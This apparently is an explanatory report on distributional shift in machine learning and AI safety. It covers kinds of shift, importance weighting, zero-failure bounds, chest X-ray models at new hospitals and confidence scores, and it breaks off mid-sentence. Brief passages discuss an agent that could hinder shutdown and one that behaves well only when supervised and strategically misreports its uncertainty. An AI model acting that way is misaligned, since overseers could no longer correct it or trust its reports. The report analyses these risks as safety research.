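# Robustness to distributional shift in AI safety: recognising incompetence and inferring from incomplete information

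## What distributional shift is, and the two abilities it demands

Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions in which a machine-learning system was trained and those in which it is used. Most systems encounter some shift. Neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. A self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because its software could not identify a person crossing the street away from a normal crosswalk. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut at UC Berkeley, lists both among the real harms that shift has helped cause.

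Engineers expect a system to lose some accuracy when conditions change. The larger safety worry is that its outputs often look as confident as before, so people may not check them.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write x for an input, such as an X-ray or a camera frame, and y for the correct answer. The training distribution, p0, gives the probability of each pair of x and y in training. The deployment distribution, p*, does the same for the system's later use. Distributional shift then means that

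p0(x, y) ≠ p*(x, y).

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang et al., 2025) uses the same definition, with "source" and "target" domains in place of p0 and p*. Any change in the joint probabilities satisfies this definition, so researchers sort shifts by what stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer does not, so p0(x) ≠ p*(x) while p0(y|x) = p*(y|x). Liu and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learned to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to label paintings. The correct label for a painted chair is still "chair", as a person sees at once, but the classifier's accuracy falls.

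In label shift, conversely, the answers become more or less common while the inputs that go with each answer look the same (p0(y) ≠ p*(y), but p0(x|y) = p*(x|y)). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector built in August from X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but more patients have it. If the true rate has risen from 0.1% to 5%, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds of pneumonia for a given X-ray by about 53, so an X-ray that rightly got a 10% chance in August should now get about 85%. A model that still uses August's base rate will give estimates that are too low, which is why Lipton and colleagues suspect that the real rate is above the 5% that the model flags.

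Concept shift is a change in what the answers mean, which changes p(y|x). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the examples of job titles, the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, and the names of soft drinks, which vary by region in the United States. Label shift also changes p(y|x), as the pneumonia calculation shows, but knowing the new base rate is enough to correct the pneumonia model, whereas after concept shift somebody has to supply new answers.

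Lipton and colleagues point out that when the training data are labelled but the data from the new conditions are not, correcting for a shift is impossible without an assumption about how the joint distribution changed. That assumption has to come from knowledge of the field. In diagnosis, for example, diseases cause symptoms, which favours assuming label shift. An analyst who instead assumed covariate shift during an epidemic would treat the probability of pneumonia given a cough as constant, even though the epidemic had raised it.

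### The 2016 statement of the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists robustness to distributional shift as one of five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its running example is a fictional cleaning robot that learned on factory floors that harsh cleaning materials work well, and then uses them in an office. In another example, the office contains a pet, which the robot has never met before and tries to wash with soap. The robot could make these mistakes even if its designers gave it exactly the right objective, because it is applying habits that were good in the place where it learned them.

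The paper's other example comes from real systems. A speech recogniser trained on clean speech does very badly on noisy speech, and often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions. Some of the paper's authors saw this in systems they had trained, but they give no figures.

The confidence matters because other safeguards depend on it. A diagnostic system that is highly confident in a wrong diagnosis won't flag the case for a doctor to check. An agent controlling a power grid might wrongly conclude that a region is short of power and that an overload is unlikely, and then cause an overload. Some safety checks are also learned models, such as a vision system that judges whether a route is clear, and these can fail silently under the same shift as the system they guard.

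Developers have plenty of labelled data from p0 and little or none from p*. Amodei and colleagues want the model to perform "reasonably" on p*, meaning that it often does well there and knows when it is doing badly, ideally so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. "Knows" here means that some signal, available when the model is used, tracks its errors. Since a model that often does well will still make some errors, safety depends mostly on this signal.

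The classic correction by importance weighting relies on the covariate shift assumption, which Amodei and colleagues call very strong and untestable. It is untestable because it concerns the correct answers, which are missing in deployment, so a system that relies on it can be wrong with nothing in the incoming data to show it. Other assumptions, such as a fixed p(x|y), are usually easier to test, but the generative models that exploit them break more easily when the model family does not contain the true distribution.

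According to the same paper, stopping is only one of the things a system could do after it detects trouble. It could also move closer to a speaker in a noisy room, try a risky chemical reaction on a small scale first, or practise on accented speech. In 2016 the authors knew of almost no work on reinforcement learning (training by reward) that attempted such things.

### Recognising incompetence, and inferring from what is left

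A system under distributional shift needs two abilities. The first is to recognise its own incompetence, which means detecting when it cannot answer reliably on a given input, whether or not that input looks unusual. The second is to infer from incomplete information, which means drawing the conclusion that the remaining evidence supports when some of the usual evidence is missing, hidden or no longer trustworthy. The first is close to the 2016 demand that a model recognise when it is performing badly, and the second has its own literature. This report pairs them to organise several lines of work, and the pairing is not any one author's thesis.

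In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), an AI system uses weather reports to answer questions about temperature, wind speed and other conditions. Then a shift affects the wind measurement, and the report reads "no wind". The paper calls an agent "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal under any distributional shift. Such an agent stops repeating the report and infers the answer from its prior probability of wind or from the other measurements.

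The formal definition treats the agent as a map from shifts to policies, so the agent receives the shift as an input and never has to discover it. A deployed system isn't told about the shift and has to discover it itself. The table compares versions of the same weather system that lack this input and differ in their abilities.

| | Infers from the remaining evidence | Does not infer |
|---|---|---|
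| **Recognises when its answers are unreliable** | Distrusts the wind report, estimates the wind from the other measurements with a margin of error, and hands over when the margin is too wide for the purpose | Distrusts the wind report and declines every question about wind, including those that the other measurements would settle |
| **Does not recognise it** | Fills in the wind from the other measurements and gives the result as fact, even on days when they say almost nothing about wind | Repeats "no wind" |

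A system that can recognise its own incompetence but cannot infer from incomplete information stops too often. This is tolerable in a laboratory test, but much less so when many machines share a few human supervisors. Plaut concedes that even well-timed requests for help may become unmanageable above some ratio of agents to supervisors.

Inference alone produces confident guesses, because the system in the lower left cell may well detect that a figure is missing but has no measure of how good its substitute is. Something similar happens in software agents. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) finds that language-model agents with explicit reasoning can be less robust when their tools return truncated or wrong data. Some of the inconsistencies barely affect a score based on how likely the returned text is, but still push the agent towards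 an action that changes something when it could have looked again.

The missing information can be an unstated constraint rather than a measurement. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to bring supplies to a certain hospital room. The request leaves out permissions and quiet hours, and the agent has to work out that both apply.

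The two abilities also support each other. Inference that produces well-calibrated probabilities gives an agent much of the information it needs to recognise its own incompetence, and that recognition helps identify which inputs the inference should leave out. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) merges the two abilities. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting on incomplete observations. The paper treats an unknown shift as one more thing the agent has not observed, and the agent keeps a joint probability distribution over the state of the world and the "domain" it is in. This approach is elegant, but the probabilities can only cover shifts that the causal model can express.

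Plaut divides the subject differently, into how to detect shift or uncertainty and how to behave after detecting it. The first is what this section calls recognition. Most developers of language models do not publish their training data, so outsiders often cannot measure shift directly, and Plaut accepts uncertainty as a proxy. The answer to the second question is to act cautiously, by asking for help or taking a safe fallback action. Inference comes between detection and action, because how cautious the weather system should be about wind depends on how much it can infer from its other instruments.

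An older name for much the same problem is "inductive ambiguity identification", which Soares and Fallenstein introduced in 2014. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues adopt the term and ask how a system can detect cases that its training data leave badly under-determined. They retell a parable about a US army network that was trained to separate Soviet from American tanks but learned to detect brightness, because all the Soviet tanks had been in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. They want a classifier that detects that its training data contain no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and asks about such cases. They judge the underlying technical challenge to be the same as in the problem Amodei and colleagues describe.

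In the parable, the training pictures included sunshine and American tanks separately, so neither element of a sunlit American tank is new. But two rules, one about tanks and one about light, fit every training picture and give different answers for this one. Talk of "unusual inputs" can hide this problem.

"Knows what it knows" learning, which Taylor and colleagues describe, turns that observation into a procedure. The learner keeps every hypothesis that remains plausible given the data so far, and classifies an input only if all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs a special symbol, a person supplies the label, and the learner discards the hypotheses that the label contradicts. Under certain conditions, the learner asks for only a limited number of labels and makes no critical errors. These conditions are severe, since one of the hypotheses has to be correct and, when Taylor and colleagues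 wrote, efficient algorithms existed only for simple families such as small finite sets or linear rules in few dimensions.

### What more training data cannot settle

Whether a system can ever resolve such an ambiguity depends on the kind of uncertainty involved. More data or knowledge would remove epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or noise. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the words to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, and the Latin *alea*, dice. A person who takes over from the machine may reduce epistemic uncertainty by having information the machine lacks, but cannot predict the toss of a fair coin any better than the machine can.

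The border between them depends on the model. A coin toss counts as chance until someone measures the coin's physical state closely enough to predict how it lands. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that, more generally, a richer model can often resolve noise into structure, except in cases like radioactive decay, where physical law makes the randomness irreducible.

Plaut's example of a coffee-making robot shows why good training does not eliminate epistemic uncertainty. In training, the work surface held only mugs and ingredients, but in use there is a vase on it. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral as far as the training data show. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the data contain no information about vases.

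Plaut grants that adding vases to the training data would deal with vases, and that broader training is probably worthwhile. But no one can list every object and circumstance in advance in a setting as open as a kitchen, and new situations keep arising after training ends. Sometimes the system's own use causes them. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks once they learn that the classifier is in service. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes shift as especially difficult for agents because their actions change the environment in which they must then act. Constant human supervision would catch the broken vase if there were enough supervisors and they reacted quickly enough.

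Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a simple version of the vase example. Suppose the input is either 0 or 1, and a hidden fair coin, J, decides the correct answer at 1. Every training example has input 0, where the answers are independent coin flips unrelated to J. Adding more of these examples never reduces the uncertainty about the answer at 1, though a single example at 1 would remove it. By the field's standard measure, the mutual information between J and the answer, all of this uncertainty is epistemic, and it stays at one bit. But the field's standard definition calls uncertainty epistemic if more training data removes it, and by that definition this uncertainty is not epistemic, because more data of the same sort never removes it.

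Young resolves this by distinguishing epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can reduce. If a system reports a single number for both, its developers can't tell which data to collect. Epistemic uncertainty is commonly estimated from the disagreement among several separately trained networks, but this can fail here too. In a noisy version of the example, where the true value was 0.368 by construction, Young's ensembles of eight small networks showed a disagreement of 0.231 early in training and 0.00035 after long training. The networks had all converged on the same hedged prediction, which made missing knowledge look like chance.

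The construction is artificial in that its training data include no inputs from the relevant region. Young shows that with a little overlap, uncertainty falls in theory as data accumulate, but that in practice, if the relevant inputs make up a tiny share of the data, a realistic number of samples still barely reduces it.

A modern robot might run on a model trained on a great deal of human text, which makes it plain that people mind when someone breaks their vases. This would remove most of the ambiguity in the vase example because, as Young's analysis explains, the text is data from elsewhere. But general text cannot settle whether this particular vase is an heirloom or something its owner has put out to be thrown away. The example is therefore weaker, but the robot still needs to recognise when it does not know the local facts or its owner's wishes.

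### When capability survives and the goal does not

In *2-D Robustness*, a short note on the Alignment Forum, Mikulik (2019) separates robustness of capabilities from robustness of alignment. A trained system in a new situation can break down, or it can keep working competently towards an objective its designers did not intend. Mikulik therefore objects to treating robustness as one quantity of which more is better, and argues that robust capabilities are good only as far as the system's alignment is equally robust. For some systems, a developer might prefer total confusion to skilled pursuit of the wrong objective, since a capable enough agent could, for instance, hinder attempts to shut it down.

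CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game, provides an example. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and by the end the agent collected it about 95% of the time. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. Plaut recounts that the agent still jumped gaps and dodged enemies with full skill, but it ignored the coin and went to the right-hand wall, the goal it had learned in training.

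Its behaviour in training could not have revealed this, because going to the wall and going for the coin were the same behaviour there. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves a general result of this kind. If an AI system learns that a shift has taken place, but the nature of the shift is completely unknown, its observed behaviour does not constrain which of two decisions it will prefer. The system becomes more predictable when it has data about the new setting that it can use to update its internal model.

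Mikulik's argument is a reason not to count better inference as a safety gain in itself, because an agent that is good at filling gaps in its evidence is also good at pursuing the wrong goal. Confused agents can also do harm, like the robot that washes the pet and the agent that overloads the grid. The argument does not count against recognising incompetence, provided that recognition extends to the goal. This is difficult because the CoinRun agent shows no ordinary sign of incompetence when it runs to the wrong wall. Plaut also suspects that moving the coin is a subtler change than most detection methods were built for.

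It would help to measure the two kinds of robustness separately, but Mikulik admits there is no obvious way to do so. A comment under the note proposes inferring the objective the system seems to pursue in the new setting, then counting the training steps a fresh system needs to do equally well at it. That count would measure capability, but measuring alignment would still require comparing the inferred objective with what the designers wanted.

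### Failures that shift does not explain

Plaut first argues that distributional shift matters because nobody would have deployed a system that did bad things in training, so bad behaviour in use probably comes from a difference between training and use. Plaut allows for exceptions, since developers may have seen a fault and judged it acceptable, or the fault may have been there all along but too rare for anyone to find.

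The argument gives too little attention to rare faults, which can cause failures in use even when p* is identical to p0. Suppose a system fails on one input in ten million. A test on a million inputs has about a 10% chance of revealing the fault, but a service that handles ten million requests a day will encounter it once a day on average. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is about this difficulty, and in particular how to estimate the frequency of catastrophic inputs when testers cannot find a single example. Calling every input missing from the training sample a case of shift would make nearly every failure in use shift by definition, and the term would explain nothing.

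Other failures are more clearly outside the scope of distributional shift. Several agents can cause harm together even when each behaves safely on its own, and most technical privacy problems have little to do with changed conditions.

Deception is harder to classify. An agent that behaves well only when supervised does fail under a shift, from supervised to unsupervised, and Plaut counts this shift as critical. But detection does not solve the problem if the agent itself detects the shift and exploits it. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would strategically misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. Plaut therefore intends the approach as part of training rather than as a monitor added after deployment. The designers would leave the agent uncertain about its true objective, which gives it an incentive to ask for help.

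## Measuring how performance changes when conditions change

To judge whether a system is safe to use, developers need to estimate how often it will fail in the conditions where it will be deployed. They usually test a model by setting aside part of their labelled data, training on the rest, and counting the model's errors on the part they set aside. Because both parts come from the same source, this count estimates the error under the training distribution, p0, which may be quite different from the error under the deployment distribution, p*.

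### Stating the conditions and testing each change

Evaluators first describe where, when and with what equipment the system will be used, then list what could differ from training. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, do this for an imaginary delivery drone. The drone's vision model was trained on daytime images, but the drone may fly at night. It may also move to a country with more pedestrians, and as its motors wear, its learned model of its own motion will slowly become wrong. They also argue for measuring the effect on the whole robot, because some perception errors spoil a landing while others do not affect it.

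Sinha and colleagues admit that it is often unclear how large a change to plan for, and leave that decision to the people who work on each application. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) suggests rough grades of change, from "in-distribution" to "very far" out of distribution. Certifiers would estimate how often the system will meet each grade and how well it performs there. They can also reduce the number of grades to assess by restricting use, for instance by allowing self-driving cars only in sunny, dry places.

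Each kind of change needs its own test. Lohn degraded 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, in ten ways and at ten strengths, and tested five neural networks on them. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, but which network did best depended on the kind of damage. Two were comparatively accurate when brightness changed, and two others when noise was added. All five lost more accuracy to many small patches than to one large patch that hid the same share of the picture, so a test with one large patch would have been a poor guide to performance in falling snow, which hides many small parts of a scene.

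Simulating a change is more practical than waiting for it, but the simulated conditions may be harder or easier for the system than the real ones. Lohn cites results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser that got 3.1% of words wrong on one set of clearly read sentences. On a noisy test set, it got 21.6% wrong where the noise was real and 42.6% wrong where the noise was simulated.

### Importance weighting

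Sometimes the developers already have labelled examples of every condition, but in the wrong proportions. They can then estimate the new error without collecting anything. Write e(x) for the chance that the model errs on input x. Its error rate in deployment is the average of e(x) over p*, and multiplying and dividing by p0(x) turns this into an average over the training distribution:

Σ p*(x) e(x) = Σ p0(x) · [p*(x)/p0(x)] · e(x)

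Importance weighting takes labelled examples from p0, multiplies each error by the weight p*(x)/p0(x), and averages the results. It needs e(x) to be the same in both settings, which holds under covariate shift, and p0(x) to be above zero wherever p*(x) is.

Suppose a hypothetical pedestrian detector is tested on images that are 95% day and 5% night. It errs on 2% of day images and 20% of night images, so its average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. The operator wants to use it half by day and half at night, and can estimate its error under those conditions by giving each day image a weight of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, and each night image a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10. The weighted average error is 11%, nearly four times the original figure, although the detector has not changed.

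The estimate is less precise than it looks. A test set of 1,000 images in the old proportions has only 50 night images, and the detector gets about 10 of them wrong. There could easily have been 13 night errors by chance, and because each one counts ten times, the estimate would then have been 14%. The further apart p0 and p* are, the more the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted examples.

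The probabilities of real images are also unknown, so the weights have to be estimated. One common way is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and convert its odds into a probability ratio. Another, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes, is to weight only by "slices" of the data that matter to the model's errors, as in the day-and-night example.

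Suppose now that a tenth of the driving will be in snow, which was absent from training, and that the rest is split evenly between day and night. The weight for snow is undefined because it would be 0.10 divided by zero. Day and night contribute 0.45 × 2% + 0.45 × 20% = 9.9% to the error. Snow adds between 0 and 10 percentage points, so the total error is between 9.9% and 19.9%. Only images of snow, or an assumption about how snow resembles something in the data, can narrow that range.

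### Why inputs alone cannot confirm covariate shift

Even where the weights exist, the 11% estimate depends on the relation between image and correct answer staying the same. Suppose that in the old city a dim, low shape at the kerb at night was nearly always a rubbish bin, and in the new city it is often a person sitting down. The pictures look alike, so the detector still outputs "no pedestrian". Its error at night rises to 40%, and the true average error is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%.

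An engineer who has only the new images sees the same data whether the true figure is 11% or 21%, which is why Amodei and colleagues call the covariate shift assumption untestable. Collecting more images, or running a better test on them, would not show which figure is correct.

A few labels would distinguish the two cases. If someone labels 100 night images from the new city, the engineer should find about 20 errors in the first case and about 40 in the second, a difference too large to put down to luck. Describing the input in finer detail, for example by separating lit streets from unlit ones, can also make the assumption more believable, but it leaves fewer examples in each group, which makes the weights less reliable.

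### Estimating error without labels

Labels are often slow or expensive to get, and researchers have recently proposed many methods for estimating the error on new data without them. All of these methods replace the missing labels with an assumption.

One group of methods estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a model is well calibrated on the new inputs, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy, so a model with 90% confidence on half of the inputs and 70% on the other half should get 80% right. Researchers often use labelled data from the old setting to learn how confidence relates to accuracy, and assume that the relation holds in the new setting.

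Other methods estimate error rates without labels by comparing several models' answers. Suppose that three models answer yes-or-no questions and that their errors are statistically independent. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs 10% of the time, any two agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Conversely, if the models do better than chance, one can calculate each model's error rate from the three pairwise rates of agreement.

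The calculation depends on the three models making independent errors. If fog hides the same pedestrians from all of them, they agree perfectly while making the same mistakes, and the calculation returns an error of zero. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can rise under shift even when the predictions are consistently wrong, and that confidence may stop tracking accuracy. The paper's method, FRAP, adds predictions from a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data. In the paper's experiments, FRAP generally did better than the methods it was compared with. That is plausible, since a model with different training should make somewhat different mistakes, but FRAP gives no protection against an input that misleads both models.

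A third approach adjusts the old labelled data to resemble the new inputs. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) does this by matching chosen statistics of the new inputs while changing the old distribution as little as possible, and reports error estimates 30–70% better than those of earlier methods on several shifts. The paper acknowledges that its method shares the limit Lipton and colleagues describe for correcting a shift. The data fit more than one answer unless the analyst assumes that something stays fixed.

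Choosing that assumption gets harder when several things change at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* notes that most research on estimating performance makes strong assumptions about where a change comes from. It considers the case where the population changes and the data also develop faults. For the pedestrian detector, that could mean more night driving and a scratched lens. Weighting by day and night would account for the extra night driving but not the scratch.

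These estimates are still useful as alarms. A sharp fall in average confidence is a good reason to collect labels. A steady estimate is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because shifts that break the assumption can leave the estimate unchanged.

### When the data only partly determine the worst case

When future conditions are uncertain, a developer may want to know a model's error in the worst of them. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) show in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* that even unlimited training data often cannot determine this error exactly. The data determine only a set of possible values, much like the range in the snow example.

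The mathematics covers linear models, in which the answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The weights are the same in every environment, but each environment shifts the inputs. Hidden common causes may also make an input and the answer vary together even though neither affects the other. Observing how the answer changes when an environment shifts the input helps separate the input's real effect from a correlation produced by a hidden cause.

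A model might predict wear in a machine from temperature and humidity after training on data from sites that differed in temperature but not in humidity. The data determine the effect of temperature, but we know only that the effect of humidity, b, lies between −C and C. If the model uses c as its estimate of b, moving the machine to a place where humidity differs by s adds (b − c)s to the prediction error. In the worst case, b has magnitude C and the opposite sign to c, so the extra squared error is (C + |c|)²s².

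This is smallest when c is zero. For a large shift in an unfamiliar direction, the safest model therefore ignores humidity, which Kostin and colleagues call abstaining in that direction. Its worst-case error from humidity is still C²s², and no algorithm can guarantee less. For small shifts, ignoring humidity wastes information that helps in ordinary conditions, so the best model makes some use of humidity.

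They tested the idea on measurements of gene activity in single cells. For each of 28 genes, a model predicted activity from three other genes. The training data combined normal cells with cells in which experimenters had switched off one of the three, and the test data contained varying shares of cells with a different one switched off. The existing robust methods did best when the test data included only the intervention seen in training. When the test data included unseen interventions, those methods did worse than ordinary regression, which makes no attempt at robustness. The method built for unseen directions pulled ahead as the share of cells with unseen interventions grew.

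So protecting a model against the wrong list of changes can be worse than not protecting it at all. The new method, however, requires somebody to supply the limit C, which can't be determined from the training data. The authors expect the results to extend to deep networks when the shifts are linear in a suitable hidden representation, but they have not shown this.

### What a run without failures proves

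For rare and serious failures, a test may record none at all. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and for small p the solution is close to

p = 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. With a thousand trials, the upper bound is 0.3%.

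This rule is demanding because industry standards require very low failure rates. In Lohn's summary, the strictest level for cars corresponds to roughly one failure in 100 million hours, and the strictest for aircraft to one in a billion hours. Demonstrating the car level by testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or more than three years for 10,000 cars running day and night. Lohn adds that the targets apply to whole functions, so engineers can combine less reliable parts if those parts fail independently. Lohn also notes that some standards reject putting a failure rate on software at all.

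The requirement that trials be independent also rules out much of the data. For example, a thousand consecutive frames from one camera on one street are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

The bound covers only p0, the distribution the trials were sampled from, so it no longer applies when conditions change. Suppose a car completes 10,000 test trips without a collision, 9,500 of them by day and 500 at night. The bound on its collision rate is 0.03% for that mixture. But a car that never crashed by day and crashed on 0.6% of night trips would still have had about a 5% chance of passing the test. If half of its trips were at night, its collision rate would be 0.3%, ten times the bound. Under covariate shift, the bound can grow by a factor as large as the largest importance weight, which here is the night trips' weight of ten. The trials included no snow, so trips in snow have no weight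 and therefore no bound, however many collision-free trips the car has made in dry weather. A software update also invalidates the bound, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

The best-known measurement of such a loss in medicine is by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested all of them on X-rays not used in training. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect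 ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | New X-rays from the same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The 0.931 overstates the benefit of pooling data. When Zech and colleagues tested the pooled model on each hospital separately, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the models trained on one hospital. The combined score was higher because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai data, where 34.2% of X-rays showed it, against 1.2% at NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, regardless of what their X-rays show, gets 0.861 on the combined test.

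A network could easily learn this rule. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. It partly used a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To check whether the difference in prevalence was the cause, the researchers built training sets that differed only in prevalence. With pneumonia at 5% in both training hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Testing only on the training hospitals would therefore have favoured the model that did worse elsewhere.

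Importance weighting on the raw images would not have corrected the estimate. If a classifier can tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, their images hardly overlap, and the weights are either close to zero or enormous. An analyst could weight by something coarser, such as the patient's age, but would then have to assume that everything left out, including the scanner, makes no difference.

The study has weaknesses. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, which left wide margins of error. The drop was statistically significant in only three of five comparisons. Scans from Mount Sinai were also labelled as pneumonia more liberally than the others, so labelling may explain some of the difference between hospitals.

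Newer models often hold up better on the same measure. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* reports that models trained on one large collection lost only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points of AUC when tested on two others. The models still ranked patients almost as well, but a hospital also needs a threshold above which the model flags a patient, and AUC does not depend on that threshold. If every score at a new hospital dropped by the same amount, the AUC would be unchanged, but the model could flag far fewer patients.

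*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested two networks trained on NIH data at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For one network, the average AUC over the findings that the sites shared fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. But with thresholds set at NIH, the same network's sensitivity to oedema (the share of true cases it flagged) fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, or about one of 121 cases, even though its AUC for oedema was still above 0.82.

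Sensitivity rose for some other findings, so no single correction would have fixed all the thresholds. Panels of radiologists had labelled the Hanoi images, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Chapagai and colleagues think the cleaner labels may explain the higher score in Hanoi.

Labels from the new hospital can correct much of this. *Deep Learning Model for Osteoporosis Screening From Chest Radiographs* tested a model from one Japanese hospital, Ageo, at another, Misato. The model's AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.734 and its sensitivity from 76.6% to 28.3%. Adding 250 examples from Misato to the training data raised sensitivity there to 65.2%, but the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared fell from 96.1% to 77.9%, so some of the gain came from flagging more people overall. With 500 local examples the AUC reached 0.818, and adding thousands more did not steadily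 improve it. A hospital that labels a few hundred of its own X-rays should keep some out of training to set the threshold and measure the error.

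## Scoring how far a model can be trusted on a given input

A hospital may know that its pneumonia model misses one case in twenty without knowing which patients those are. To find them, it needs a score, a number computed for each X-ray that indicates how far to trust the model's answer. The main scores are computed differently and, less obviously, measure different things.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

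A score for how unusual an input is can raise false alarms and miss errors. Suppose a robot learned to drive in corridors with white walls, and somebody repaints the walls green. The score would flag every camera image, even though the robot steers as well as before. The same score would miss the error when a pedestrian detector mistakes a person sitting at the kerb for a rubbish bin in an ordinary-looking image.

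Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, define a model's competency on an image x as the probability that its answer is right. Let D be the event that the image comes from the training distribution. Then

P(right | x) = P(right | x, D) · P(D | x) + P(right | x, not D) · P(not D | x)

The training data provide little information about the second term, which describes how well the model performs on unfamiliar images. Pohland and Tomlin leave this term out and use the first as a lower bound. They estimate P(right | x, D) with a calibrated classifier and P(D | x) from the image's distance to the training classes.

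In the green corridor, the first factor might be 0.98 and the second 0.10, so the score would be 0.098 even if the robot's true chance of being right were 0.97. The bound is conservative, and a robot that relied on it would stop whenever the decor changed, even if it was still likely to be right.

*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022) first treats detecting wrong answers and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate tasks, then combines them. To detect wrong answers, the thesis proposes measuring confidence by the probability the network gives to the true class. If a network gives a photo of a dog 60% for "cat" and 40% for "dog", its largest probability is 60% but its true-class probability is 40%. The true class is unknown when the model is in use, so Corbière trains a second network to predict this probability. On image classification and segmentation, the prediction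 detected failures better than strong existing measures.

### The largest class probability

A classifier computes a raw value z_k, called a logit, for each class k and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities. If a classifier of cats and dogs gives a photo logits of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 98%. With logits of 2 and 1.8, it is 55%, which suggests the photo lies near the border between the two classes.

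The score needs no extra computation and is good at finding such borderline cases. But the probabilities cover only the known classes, so none is assigned to "neither". An aeroplane that happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs can also get 98%.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in 14 networks trained on ImageNet. It used the largest probability and similar scores, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, more than 60% of the foreign images passed as familiar. On pictures of striped textures, the scores did about as well as chance.

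The score also raises false alarms. Many ordinary ImageNet photos show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network divides its probability among them. Li and colleagues compared such photos with images of classes absent from training. A random image from an absent class scored as more suspicious than a random multi-object photo only about 60% of the time (an AUC of about 0.6).

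In one of their results, a language model that judged with 96% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another was given sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI, and the score classed over 95% of them as familiar. But SNLI uses the same task, so the model may have answered many of the pairs correctly. The result therefore shows that the score failed to detect that the pairs came from elsewhere, but doesn't prove that it failed to detect wrong answers. The aeroplane example leaves no such doubt, because both available answers are wrong.

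### Calibration and its measurement

A largest probability of 0.9 is a 90% chance of being right only if the model is calibrated. To check this, evaluators sort labelled examples into bins by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error,

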